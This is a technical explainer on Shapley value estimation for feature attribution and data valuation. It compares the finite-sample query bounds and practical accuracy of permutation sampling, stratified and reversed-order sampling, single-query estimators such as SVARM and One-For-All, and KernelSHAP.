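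Bounding the ℓ2 error through the maximum error takes n times as many orders, so the number of queries grows like n² ln n. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) prove the bound this way in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* and treat it as the baseline other estimators should beat.

With n = 20, δ = 0.05 and v between 0 and 1, so that r = 2, the formulas give:

| Guarantee for all twenty features | Orders | Queries |
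|---|---|---|
| Maximum error below 0.05 | 5,348 | 101,614 |
| Maximum error below 0.01 | 133,693 | 2,540,169 |
| ℓ2 error below 0.05 | 106,954 | 2,032,128 |
| Exact values by full enumeration | – | 1,048,576 |

The first guarantee takes about a tenth as many queries as exact computation, or 17 minutes instead of almost three hours at ten milliseconds a query. The next two take more queries than there are coalitions, so a user who wants either is better off enumerating all coalitions, which gives exact values. The comparison changes quickly as features are added. For a maximum error below 0.01, permutation sampling first needs fewer queries than enumeration at 22 features, where the bound gives about 2.8 million queries and there are 4.2 million coalitions.

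The choice of r needs care because r can be twice the range of v. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) notes that contributions to prediction accuracy lie between −1 and 1, which makes r = 2, but its formula for this case uses r = 1. For one player and ε = δ = 0.05, that formula gives 738 orders instead of 2,952. Jia and colleagues define r as the range of v and include the missing factor of four in their formula.

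The smaller value is correct if v is monotone, since no contribution is then negative. In that case 1,337 orders, or 25,405 queries, are enough for a maximum error below 0.05. Monotonicity helps even more with the ℓ2 error. The contributions along one order are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so their squares also add up to at most 1. The mean squared ℓ2 error after m orders is therefore at most 1/m, and Chebyshev's inequality gives 1/(δε²) = 8,000 orders for any number of players. With twenty features that is 152,002 queries instead of two million. The general bound is much larger because it also covers functions that jump up and down many times along a single order. Most models are not monotone in this sense, since revealing a feature can lower a prediction.

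Filling in absent features from random rows doesn't change the number of orders needed. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, each sampled contribution still lies between −1 and 1, so 5,348 orders still suffice. If v averages over a hundred baselines, computing that average at every step would take about ten million model runs. With one random baseline per order, the same guarantee takes 106,961 runs, because the orders share only the run with all real values. However, the estimates no longer add up to exactly the right total.

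### How pessimistic the bound is

Jansma's climate experiment allows a comparison between the bound and actual errors. The players are fourteen influences on the climate, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic eruptions. The value of a coalition is the warming above 2°C, summed over the years to 2100, that a simplified climate model predicts when only the coalition's influences depart from their baseline. With all fourteen, the value is 141.3 degree-years. Fourteen players have 16,384 coalitions, few enough that the exact Shapley values were available.

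Over 200 repetitions with 25 random orders each, the median number of model runs was 292 and the median maximum error was 4.76 degree-years. Carbon dioxide alone accounts for 126.81 degree-years, so this accuracy is enough to identify the main cause but too coarse for the smaller ones. Without further knowledge of the model, the bound for 25 orders and δ = 0.05 allows an error of at least 100 degree-years. A median error should be smaller than a limit that holds 95 percent of the time, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, and most contributions vary far less than the range permits. Bounds that use the variance observed in the sample can narrow this gap.

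The error falls slowly as more orders are sampled. With 10,000 orders the median error was 0.253 degree-years, about a nineteenth of the error with 25 and close to the twentieth that the square-root rule predicts. Those 10,000 orders included 15,956 of the 16,384 coalitions, so running the model on the other 428 would have been enough to compute the exact values. Permutation sampling would still give only an estimate, because it weights each coalition by how often it was drawn instead of by its known weight in the formula.

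Users often draw far fewer orders than the bound requires. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) describes a method that divides a model's output among the channels at each position of its input. The paper proves the same Hoeffding and union bound, but its experiments use at most ten orders per position, and it notes that a small fixed number is not enough for every game. In the twenty-feature example, ten orders guarantee only a maximum error of 1.16, whereas returning 0 for every feature guarantees a maximum error of 1 with no queries. Ten orders may well be adequate for a particular model, but only measurements can show that.

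### Stratifying by coalition size

The first way to get more out of each sample is to control the size of the coalitions. Let φᵢ,ₖ be player i's average contribution to coalitions of size k. All sizes from 0 to n − 1 have the same total weight, so

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ φᵢ,ₖ.

Stratified sampling fixes in advance how many samples to take of each size, meaning the number of features that precede the one being evaluated, and averages the results for the n sizes. With random orders, the number of samples of each size varies by chance. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least ten of its twenty features are present, and 0 otherwise. A feature contributes 1 only if exactly nine others precede it, so its Shapley value is 1/20. One sample of each size gives that value exactly. With twenty random orders, there is a 36 percent chance that the estimate is 0, as in the earlier example where a feature had to come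 last.

For a total of m sampled contributions, let σₖ be the standard deviation within size k. The variance of the estimate is then

- (average of σₖ² + variance of the φᵢ,ₖ across sizes) / m with random orders,
- (average of σₖ²) / m with the same number of samples for each size,
- (average of σₖ)² / m with samples in proportion to σₖ, the optimal allocation.

Each of these is at most as large as the one before. Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal allocation never has a larger variance than random orders. But the user does not know σₖ and has to estimate or guess it. *Improving polynomial estimation* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) applies the optimal allocation and reports gains from stratification of around 30 percent on average and more than 80 percent in the best case.

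Wu and colleagues measured larger gains in data valuation, where the players are training points and v is the accuracy of a model trained on them. With 100 training points and nine datasets, sampling every coalition size equally often cut the variance by a factor of 16 to 25 at the same number of sampled contributions. An extra training point usually matters less when there are already many, so they also tried sampling small coalitions more often. This reduced the variance further on most datasets, roughly by half on some. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because each stratified contribution takes two queries, while a walk through an order takes about one per contribution.

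A smaller variance does not by itself give a better finite-sample guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same required number of contributions as before when the stratified estimate samples every coalition size equally. Wu and colleagues' bound for an allocation that favours small coalitions is larger by a factor of (ln n + 1)², or about 16 for twenty players.

The guarantee improves only if the user knows how the range of contributions, rₖ, depends on the coalition size k. If the number of samples at each size is proportional to rₖ, Hoeffding's inequality holds with the average of the rₖ in place of r. Maleki and colleagues consider games in which v(S) lies between two multiples of |S|, so the bound on rₖ is proportional to k + 1. The average is then about half the maximum, which cuts the required number of samples to about a quarter. They give more samples to large coalitions, which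 is the opposite of what works in data valuation.

Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, assume instead that a training point's contribution to k others is at most c/k for some constant c, which holds for several common learning methods. They prove that on the order of ln n sampled coalitions are then enough to estimate one training point's value to within a fixed ε. But the values themselves can shrink as n grows, which makes the same ε less useful. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, show that when v depends smoothly on the pooled data, the value of one dataset among n typically shrinks like ln(n)/n. For a thousand datasets that ratio is 0.007, so an error of 0.05 could be several times the value. The assumption also doesn't hold for input features in general.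 In a model that outputs 1 only when all features are present, a feature contributes nothing unless all the others are already there.

Stratification also requires a minimum number of samples, because each of the n players has n coalition sizes to sample. The version by Castro Cantalejo and colleagues needs at least 2n² sampled contributions, or 800 for twenty features and 22,898 for 107. *Approximating the Shapley Value with Many Players* (2026) describes a hybrid method that enumerates all coalitions at the sizes that have few of them and samples the rest. With twenty players, querying every coalition of at most two or at least eighteen players takes 422 queries. This gives each player's exact average contribution at four of the twenty sizes, which together carry a fifth of the total weight.

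### Reversed orders

A simpler method is to follow every random order with its reverse. A player who joins early in the first order joins late in the second, so its two contributions often fall on opposite sides of its Shapley value. The coalitions in the reversed order are the complements of those in the original, so this method is the counterpart of paired sampling in regression methods.

With a product such as x₂·x₃, whichever feature comes second in the order gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the other feature, so each averages 1/2, which is its exact Shapley value. One order and its reverse therefore give exact Shapley values whenever v is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two features. With twenty features, this takes 40 queries.

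Let σ² be the variance of one contribution and γ the covariance between a contribution and its counterpart in the reversed order. Jansma gives the variance of the average over K pairs as

(σ² + γ) / (2K),

compared with σ²/(2K) for 2K independent orders. Reversal therefore helps exactly when γ is negative. It can also do harm. If v is the outcome of a majority vote among three players, the second player in line always completes the majority, and the same player is second in the reversed order. The second walk is then wasted, and the variance is twice that of independent orders.

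In the climate model, pairing each order with its reverse reduced the error by a factor of about 6.5. With 50 orders arranged in 25 pairs, the median maximum error was 0.52 degree-years, compared with about 3.4 for 50 independent orders, estimated from the square-root rule. The ratio was the same at 10,000 orders, where the median error fell from 0.253 to 0.0388. Matching this accuracy with independent orders would take about 42 times as many.

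None of this improves the guarantee for arbitrary v. The two contributions in a pair are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality has to count their average as one sample, and that average can vary as widely as a single contribution, as it does in the majority vote. In the running example, the guarantee would need 5,348 pairs, or 203,226 queries, which is twice the number proved sufficient for independent orders.

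### Quasi-random orders

A more general idea from numerical integration, called quasi-random sampling, is to spread the sample points evenly instead of drawing them independently. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) adapt it to orders in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*. They measure how similar two orders are with the Mallows kernel, which decreases exponentially with the share of player pairs that the two orders rank differently. A procedure called kernel herding then picks each new order to be as unlike the earlier ones as possible.

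For this approach they derive an error bound of the form

|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≤ D · V.

The discrepancy D measures how unevenly the chosen orders are spread and can be computed without any queries. V measures how strongly player i's contribution varies from one order to another, and it can't be computed directly for a black-box model. The bound can therefore be used to rank sets of orders, but not to determine how many orders are enough. Under suitable conditions, herding reduces the error in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. In practice, herding's advantage in D shrinks as players are added. With 1,000 orders of ten players, D was 0.013 for herding and 0.027 for reversed pairs, but with fifty players it was 0.023 and 0.027.

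Two other methods start from points on a sphere and turn each point into an order by sorting its coordinates. Orthogonal sampling takes n − 1 random directions at right angles to one another and their opposites, which gives 2(n − 1) well-separated orders, including the reversal of each. The other method uses a Sobol sequence, a standard set of evenly spread points. Mitchell and colleagues prove that the orthogonal estimate is unbiased. Its variance depends on the covariances between the orders in a set, which they measure but do not bound for general v. The known convergence rates for Sobol points in a cube do not apply to orders.

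The experiments used boosted decision trees on six datasets with 8 to 107 features. A tree algorithm computed the exact Shapley values. Among the existing methods, reversed pairs had the smallest error on every dataset, ahead of stratified sampling wherever stratification was feasible. Herding did well on the datasets with 8 and 10 features but worse than reversed pairs on those with 90 and 107. Sobol orders did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six datasets. Orthogonal sampling was about as accurate as reversed pairs for small samples and more accurate for larger ones on all six datasets.

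## Can one query be used for every player at once?

Each query in permutation sampling contributes to only two players' estimates. But every coalition's value has a non-zero weight in the formula for every player's Shapley value, so a single query could update all n estimates. Estimators that do this reduce the number of queries proved sufficient for a given ℓ2 error by roughly a factor of n. However, they use the values v(S) themselves instead of differences between them, which gives them a weakness that permutation sampling lacks.

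### A weighted average of single values

Write s for the size of S, and K(s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!) for the number of coalitions of that size. Collecting the subset formula by coalition gives

φᵢ = (v(N) − v(∅))/n + Σ_{S ≠ ∅, N} aᵢ(S) · v(S) / K(s),

where aᵢ(S) is 1/s if i belongs to S and −1/(n − s) if it does not. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, show that several sampling methods amount to estimating a sum of this kind. The general recipe is:

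1. Query v(∅) and v(N) once.
2. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability q_s, then draw a coalition S of that size, all being equally likely, and query it.
3. Add v(S)/(s·q_s) to the score of every player in S, and subtract v(S)/((n − s)·q_s) from the score of every other player.
4. After T coalitions, divide the scores by T and add (v(N) − v(∅))/n to each.

Dividing by q_s corrects for how often each size comes up, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of positive probabilities.

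In the three-feature example, f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, let both sizes have probability 1/2. A coalition of one player then adds 2v(S) to its member's score and subtracts v(S) from the other two. A coalition of two adds v(S) to each member and subtracts 2v(S) from the player left out. The six possible queries change the scores as follows:

| Coalition | v(S) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
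| {1} | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Adding (2 − 0)/3 to each average gives the Shapley values (1, 1/2, 1/2). Every row sums to zero, so the estimates have the correct total after any number of queries. However, a single query gives a very poor estimate. For example, querying only {2, 3} gives (−4/3, 5/3, 5/3).

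The table also shows where the noise comes from. If a model returns 0.9 whatever features are present, permutation sampling gives every feature exactly 0 after one order, because all the differences are 0. The recipe above instead multiplies 0.9 by scores that cancel only on average. Part of this noise can be removed by subtracting the same number from the values of all coalitions of a given size. The estimate stays unbiased because each player's score averages to zero over those coalitions. Li and colleagues point out that the number can be any function of the size. If v lies between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 from every value makes each at most 1/2 in magnitude, which cuts the squared-error bounds given below to a quarter of their size.

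### From group testing to One-For-All

The 2019 paper by Jia and colleagues that set permutation sampling as the baseline for data valuation also proposed the first estimator in this line with a finite-sample guarantee. Their method, group testing, estimates the differences between players' Shapley values. In φᵢ − φⱼ, every coalition that contains both players or neither cancels out. If q_s is proportional to 1/s + 1/(n − s), all the remaining coalitions get the same weight, 2H_{n−1}. Here H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is a harmonic number, which grows like ln k. The algorithm then looks for n values that sum to the correct total and match all the estimated differences to within a tolerance.

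Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, tightened the analysis by a factor of eight and simplified the algorithm by adding a dummy player who never changes v. The dummy's Shapley value is 0, so the difference between player i's value and the dummy's is φᵢ, and the algorithm only has to estimate n differences instead of n(n − 1)/2. This saves another factor of two. The resulting query bound for the ℓ2 error is of order (n/ε²) · ln n · ln(n/δ), compared with (n²/ε²) · ln(n/δ) for permutation sampling.

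For twenty features the improvement is small. With v between 0 and 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives roughly 1.5 million queries, against two million for permutation sampling, and full enumeration takes fewer queries than either. Most queries contribute nothing to the estimated difference between two given players' values, because only a share 1/H_{n−1} of the sampled coalitions (28 percent for twenty players) contains exactly one of the two. Wang and Jia cite several studies in which group testing was not noticeably more accurate than permutation sampling. They attribute this to the lower variance of sampled marginal contributions when n is small.

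A much simpler method, which Wang and Jia call maximum sample reuse, works for Banzhaf values. It draws coalitions uniformly from all 2^n and estimates each player's value as the average value of the drawn coalitions that include the player minus the average value of those that don't. They prove that on the order of (1/ε²) · ln(n/δ) queries suffice for the maximum error, and n times as many for the ℓ2 error. They also prove that no single distribution over coalitions makes this subtraction work for Shapley values. A coalition of size s would need a probability proportional to 1/(s·K(s)) when estimating the values of its members and to 1/((n − s)·K(s)) when estimating those of other players, and these differ unless s is half of n.

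Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, get around the conflict by alternating between two distributions. Their algorithm, SVARM, draws one coalition with size probabilities proportional to 1/s and updates the "with" averages of its members. It draws the next with probabilities proportional to 1/(n − s) and updates the "without" averages of the players left out. After 2n warm-up queries, the variance of one player's estimate is at most

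2Hₙ (σ₊² + σ₋²) / (T − 2n),

where σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of v over coalitions with and without the player. If v lies between 0 and 1, each of these is at most 1/4, so with twenty players the variance is at most 3.6/(T − 40). For permutation sampling the corresponding limit is about 19/T. The harmonic number appears because each draw updates a given player with probability only 1/Hₙ.

Although the variance is smaller, the bound on the chance of a large error is weaker. Kolpaczki and colleagues' exponential bound allows for players who receive only half the expected number of updates. Combined with a union bound over twenty features, it requires about 162,000 queries to keep the maximum error below 0.05, while permutation sampling requires 101,614.

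The second algorithm, Stratified SVARM, keeps separate averages for each player and each coalition size. Any coalition can then update all n players, because the two sets of weights no longer conflict once the size is fixed. The variance of its estimates depends only on how much v varies among coalitions of the same size. In tests with 14 words, image regions or table columns as players, it was clearly more accurate than unbiased KernelSHAP, and a version that never repeats a coalition was about as accurate as ordinary KernelSHAP.

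Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, keep the same kind of averages but choose the size probabilities to minimise an error bound. Their estimator computes the averages for sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n exactly, with 2n + 2 queries, and samples the rest. It is called One-For-All because the stored averages can be recombined into Banzhaf values and many related quantities without new queries. For Shapley values, the ℓ2 bound is of order (n/ε²) · ln(n/δ), which has one fewer logarithmic factor than the group testing bound. In their experiments, One-For-All converged to the Shapley values fastest of the twelve estimators.

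These stratified methods use a lot of memory because they store on the order of n² averages. With 3,072 pixel values as features, that is nearly twenty million numbers for one explanation. The recipe at the start of the section stores only n scores. Unbiased KernelSHAP, introduced by Covert and Lee, is that recipe with q_s proportional to 1/(s(n − s)). SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, extends it to other ways of sharing credit. For Shapley values, SHAP-IQ is the same estimator with v(∅) subtracted from each queried value.

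| Estimator | Proved bound, up to a constant factor | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | (n²/ε²) · ln(n/δ) queries | ℓ2 error |
| Group testing | (n/ε²) · ln n · ln(n/δ) queries | ℓ2 error |
| Maximum sample reuse (Banzhaf values only) | (1/ε²) · ln(n/δ) queries | maximum error |
| SVARM | ln n / (T − 2n) | variance for one player |
| One-For-All | (n/ε²) · ln(n/δ) queries | ℓ2 error |
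| Unbiased KernelSHAP, SHAP-IQ | (n/ε²) · ln n · ln(1/δ) queries | ℓ2 error |
| Recipe with the best size probabilities | (n/ε²) · ln(1/δ) queries | ℓ2 error |

The last two rows follow from a 2026 result by Li and colleagues.

### Bounding the whole error vector at once

Earlier proofs bounded each player's error by ε/√n and then applied a union bound over the n players, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(n/δ). Li and colleagues suspected that the added ln n came from the method of proof, because Chen, Seshadri and colleagues had already proved that on the order of n/(ε²δ) queries, with no ln n, are enough for a similar estimator. That estimator is essentially One-For-All with less memory.

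They therefore treat the error as a single vector. Let X₁, …, X_T be independent random vectors with the same distribution and mean zero. Suppose that their squared length is at most σ² on average and that their length never exceeds B. Then, for every ε up to 3σ²/B,

P( ‖(X₁ + … + X_T)/T‖₂ ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −Tε² / (4σ²) ).

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, because the proof never handles coordinates individually. The proof follows work by Yurinsky and bounds the average of cosh(λ‖X₁ + … + X_T‖₂) for a suitable λ. The series for this function contains only even powers of the sum's length, which expand into products of inner products between the vectors. Any product in which some vector occurs exactly once averages to zero, because the vectors are independent and have mean zero. The remaining products are at most the products of the vectors' lengths. The rest of the proof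 is the standard argument for a sum of ordinary numbers.

To apply the inequality, we need the average squared length of one query's contribution. A coalition of size s gives s players the score v(S)/(s·q_s) and n − s players the score −v(S)/((n − s)·q_s). The squares add up to

v(S)² · n / ( s(n − s) · q_s² ).

If |v| is at most C, averaging over the random size gives at most nC²·D, where

D = Σ_{s=1}^{n−1} 1 / ( s(n − s) · q_s ).

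Subtracting the mean of the contributions can only reduce this average, so σ² = nC²·D is a valid choice. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ gives

T = (4nDC²/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

queries for an ℓ2 error below ε, besides v(∅) and v(N). Everything that depends on the choice of size probabilities is in D.

### Which sizes to sample

Small values of q_s make D large, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best compromise:

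( Σ 1/√(s(n − s)) )² ≤ ( Σ q_s ) · ( Σ 1/(s(n − s)·q_s) ) = D.

The two sides are equal only if q_s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). The smallest possible D is therefore

D* = ( Σ_{s=1}^{n−1} 1/√(s(n − s)) )².

D* is less than π², or about 9.87, for any number of players. The sum equals (1/n) Σ g(s/n), where g(x) = 1/√(x(1 − x)). This is the total area of n − 1 rectangles with width 1/n and heights g(s/n). Because g falls until x = 1/2 and rises afterwards, each rectangle fits under the curve if we place it to the left of s/n when s/n ≤ 1/2 and to the right otherwise. The area under the curve from 0 to 1 is π, so the sum is less than π.

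Li and Yu had derived the same size probabilities for One-For-All, and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues had arrived at them as a geometric mean of two older choices. One is the KernelSHAP distribution, proportional to 1/(s(n − s)). The other makes all sizes from 1 to n − 1 equally likely, as in leverage score sampling, a regression method. With either of these, D equals 2H_{n−1}(n − 1)/n, so it grows with the logarithm of n:

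| Players | D*, best probabilities | D, KernelSHAP or equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.18 | 6.74 |
| 100 | 8.12 | 10.25 |
| 1,000 | 9.30 | 14.95 |

The older distributions produce their longest score vectors from the coalitions they draw too rarely. These are the very small and very large coalitions under equal probabilities, and the medium-sized ones under KernelSHAP's. Under the best distribution, the squared length is nD*·v(S)² for every coalition, so contributions differ in length only because v(S) differs. In practice, the older distributions need modestly more queries than the best one, 9 percent more for twenty players and about 60 percent more for a thousand.

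Li and colleagues state in a corollary, which includes the extra logarithm, that unbiased KernelSHAP needs at most (8C²·n ln n/ε²) · ln(2/δ) queries. For the version with equal probabilities, the bound has 72 in place of 8. These constants are slightly too low because the proof replaces H_{n−1} with the smaller ln n; for twenty players, H_{n−1} is 3.55 and ln n is 3.00. The second bound is nine times larger because that version also subtracts a straight line in s from 0 to v(N) − v(∅), which could triple the largest magnitude of the values; the size probabilities don't cause the difference.

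Subtracting such a line tends to help with real models, because a model's output often moves steadily from v(∅) towards v(N) as features are added, and the line removes that part of the variation. In Li and colleagues' experiments with boosted decision trees trained on twelve datasets, the estimator that used the best size probabilities and subtracted the line was sometimes much more accurate for Shapley values than their own method, Adalina, which subtracts an estimated constant.

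### The count for twenty features

In the running example v lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 gives C = 1/2, and D* is 6.18. An ℓ2 error below 0.05 with a failure chance of at most 0.05 then takes

4 · 20 · 6.18 · (1/4) / 0.0025 · ln 40 ≈ 182,000 queries.

That many queries would take half an hour at ten milliseconds each, and is about a sixth of the number needed for full enumeration. Without the subtraction, C would be 1 and the count would be four times as large. The bound for One-For-All gives about 364,000 if the number of coalitions of each size is fixed in advance. For the first estimator, Chebyshev's inequality gives 247,000, which is not much more than the vector bound gives. But if the failure chance has to be 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality gives 12.4 million and the vector bound only 376,000.

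An ℓ2 error of 0.05 is a strict target for twenty features. Many users would accept a root-mean-square error of 0.05 per feature, which corresponds to an ℓ2 error of 0.05·√20 ≈ 0.224. This looser target requires one-twentieth as many queries, about 9,100, which take about a minute and a half.

The number of features cancels out of the formula for this measure. Since D* is below π², fewer than 14,600 queries guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.05 for a model with any number of features. But the Shapley values may shrink as features are added, so the same error can be larger relative to them.

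### Comparison with permutation sampling

Permutation sampling and the single-query recipe change places depending on which guarantee one asks for:

| Guarantee for all twenty features, δ = 0.05 | Permutation sampling | Single-query recipe, vector bound |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error below 0.05 | 101,614 | about 9,100 |
| Maximum error below 0.05 | 101,614 | about 182,000 |
| ℓ2 error below 0.05 | 2,032,128 | about 182,000 |

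The count for permutation sampling is the same in the first two rows because its proof bounds each player's error separately, and a maximum error below 0.05 implies a root-mean-square error below 0.05. The vector bound limits only the total ℓ2 error, which could all fall on one player. Guaranteeing that every player's error is below 0.05 therefore requires a total below 0.05.

The middle row therefore reflects the method of proof more than the quality of the estimator. By symmetry, the average squared score is the same for every player, so one player's contribution per query has a variance of at most D*C², or 1.55. Bernstein's inequality resembles Hoeffding's but uses the variance as well as the range. Applying it to each player and taking a union bound over all twenty gives about 8,800 queries for a maximum error below 0.05, less than a tenth of the count for permutation sampling. Li and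 Yu prove a per-player bound of this kind as a step towards their ℓ2 theorem. The vector bound is itself somewhat loose, because its factor of 4 comes from a final simplification. The inequality one line earlier in the proof gives about 92,000 queries instead of 182,000.

The vector inequality also applies to permutation sampling, with each random order as one sample. It again removes the logarithm of n, but a vector of n contributions of up to 1 each can have a squared length of n, and each order takes n − 1 queries. The number of queries is therefore still of order n²/ε², or 2.2 million in the running example. The saving of a factor of n comes from reusing each query for all players.

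All of this concerns the worst function in the class. For a particular function, either method can be more accurate, as two simple models show. Suppose v(S) is 1 if the number of features in S is odd and 0 if it is even. Every feature's contribution is then 1 or −1, which is the most variation possible. With a thousand queries, permutation sampling has a root-mean-square error of about 0.14 per feature, while the single-query recipe has an error of 0.04. Suppose instead that v(S) is 1 if S contains feature 1 and 0 otherwise. Permutation sampling then returns the exact values after a single order, but the recipe's error is still about 0.04. The recipe's error barely changes because it depends almost entirely on the function's magnitude, which is 1/2 on every coalition for both functions after subtracting 1/2.

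Most trained models probably lie between these extremes, but for some classes, such as monotone functions, the comparison can be made precise. The squared contributions of a monotone function along one order add up to at most 1, so the vector inequality guarantees that permutation sampling has an ℓ2 error below 0.05 with 5,903 orders, or about 112,000 queries. Monotonicity doesn't lower the recipe's query count, which stays at 182,000 by the same inequality, because the model that depends only on feature 1 is monotone. Permutation sampling therefore has the better ℓ2 guarantee for monotone functions, with this number of players or any larger number.

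## How does KernelSHAP work, and why was it hard to analyse?

The noise in the single-query recipe comes from the size of v(S), even for a model that depends on a single feature. KernelSHAP also uses every query to estimate all players' values, but it fits an additive function to the results, so only the part of v that no additive function can match causes error. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in their 2017 paper on SHAP, and it became one of the most popular ways to estimate Shapley values. The first finite-sample bound for it came eight years after that paper.

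### A regression whose coefficients are Shapley values

Suppose we approximate v by an additive function, which gives each player i a fixed credit xᵢ and predicts v(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ for coalition S. The misfit of S is this prediction minus v(S). Among all vectors x whose entries add up to v(N) − v(∅), the Shapley values are the one that minimises

L(x) = Σ_{S ≠ ∅, N} w(|S|) · (misfit of S)², with w(s) = 1 / ( K(s) · s(n − s) ),

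where K(s) is again the number of coalitions of size s. Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent formulation in econometrics in 1988. Lundberg and Lee reached it from another direction and noticed the parallel while preparing their paper. They started from LIME, an explanation method that fits a weighted linear model around one input but chooses the weights by rule of thumb, and worked out which weights produce Shapley values. Their formula has an extra factor n − 1, which does not affect the minimum. It also gives ∅ and N infinite weight, which amounts to requiring that the fit be exact on both.

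In the three-feature example, f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, all six weights are 1/6. The credits must add up to 2, so x₁ + x₂ = 2 − x₃, and the misfit of {1, 2} is 1 − x₃. Treating the other two-player coalitions the same way gives

6 · L(x) = 2(x₁ − 1)² + x₂² + (1 − x₂)² + x₃² + (1 − x₃)².

No term now contains more than one credit, and the minimum is at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1/2 and x₃ = 1/2. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to the required total.

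The general proof, which follows the same lines as one by Musco and Witter, depends on the factor s(n − s). At the minimum, shifting a little credit from one player to another cannot lower the loss. The weighted sum of misfits over the coalitions that contain i must therefore be the same for every i. To see how this sum depends on x, take two players i and j. A share s(n − s)/(n(n − 1)) of the coalitions of size s contains i but not j, and all coalitions of that size together have weight 1/(s(n − s)). The product is 1/(n(n − 1)) whatever the size, so over the n − 1 sizes the coalitions with i but not j have a total weight of 1/n. It follows that the credits enter player i's sum only as xᵢ/n plus a number common to all players, and

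xᵢ = n · Σ_{S∋i} w(|S|) · ( v(S) − v(∅) ) + c,

where c is the same for everyone and makes the total correct. In the example the sums, multiplied by n, are 3/2, 1 and 1, and c is −1/2. Writing c out in full turns this expression into the weighted sum of single values behind the single-query recipe. With other weights, the best-fitting credits are in general not Shapley values.

### The same fit on a sample

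The full regression needs v on every coalition, so it saves no queries. KernelSHAP solves it on a sample:

1. Query v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then draw a coalition of that size, all being equally likely, and query it.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are m coalitions.
4. Among all vectors with the correct total, find the one with the smallest sum of squared misfits on the sampled coalitions, counting each coalition as often as it came up.

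Step 4 uses no weights because step 2 already draws each coalition with probability proportional to its weight. With twenty features, a coalition of one feature has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. Coalitions of size 1 and 19 make up 30 percent of the draws, although there are only 40 of them, while coalitions of size 10 make up less than 3 percent.

Suppose the first two draws in the three-feature example are {2} and {3}. Both return 0, so the best fit is (2, 0, 0), which assigns the whole total to feature 1. Adding {1, 2} changes the estimate to (3/2, 0, 1/2), and then adding {1, 3} makes it exact.

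Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution in closed form. Let z be the column of zeros and ones that marks the members of S, and let Â and b̂ be the averages of zzᵀ and z·(v(S) − v(∅)) over the m draws. Entry (i, j) of Â is the share of sampled coalitions that contain both i and j. If Â has an inverse, the estimate is

φ̂ = Â⁻¹( b̂ − λ**1** ),

where **1** is the vector of ones and the number λ makes the total correct.

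The SHAP library uses a more elaborate version, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes in detail. The program goes through coalition sizes in pairs, starting with 1 and n − 1 and moving inwards. It includes all coalitions of both sizes if the remaining budget is large enough that it would expect to draw each of them anyway. With twenty features and a budget of 1,000 coalitions, it includes all 40 coalitions of one or nineteen features, but it would need a budget of about 1,750 to include all those of two or eighteen. The program then draws coalitions at random from the remaining sizes, adds the complement of each (except for coalitions of exactly half the features), and weights each coalition by the number of times it came up.

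These changes matter most when the budget approaches full enumeration. To collect all 2^20 coalitions, Olsen and Jullum needed on average 80.7 million draws with simple paired sampling and 2.3 million with the library's scheme. They also removed a source of noise from the weights. Two coalitions of the same size can be drawn different numbers of times by chance, so they replaced each count with its expected value, given that the coalition was drawn at least once. In their experiments, their best version matched the SHAP library's accuracy with 5 to 50 percent fewer queries.

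### Why finite-sample bounds were scarce

Maleki and colleagues published finite-sample bounds for plain sampling in 2013, four years before KernelSHAP appeared, but nobody had a bound for an estimator that solves a regression on sampled coalitions. Musco and Witter knew of no such bound for KernelSHAP when they first submitted their paper on leverage scores, and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues still described one as "elusive" in 2025.

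Chebyshev's inequality, Hoeffding's inequality and the vector inequality behind the bounds for the single-query recipe all apply to averages of independent terms. Â and b̂ are both such averages, and each is correct on average. But KernelSHAP multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, and inverting an average does not give the average of the inverses. The same draws also determine both factors, so the factors are correlated. Each new coalition changes how much every earlier one influences the estimate. Covert and Lee therefore could not calculate the mean or variance of φ̂. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues attribute the earlier lack of proofs to the ratios of correlated random variables in this closed form.

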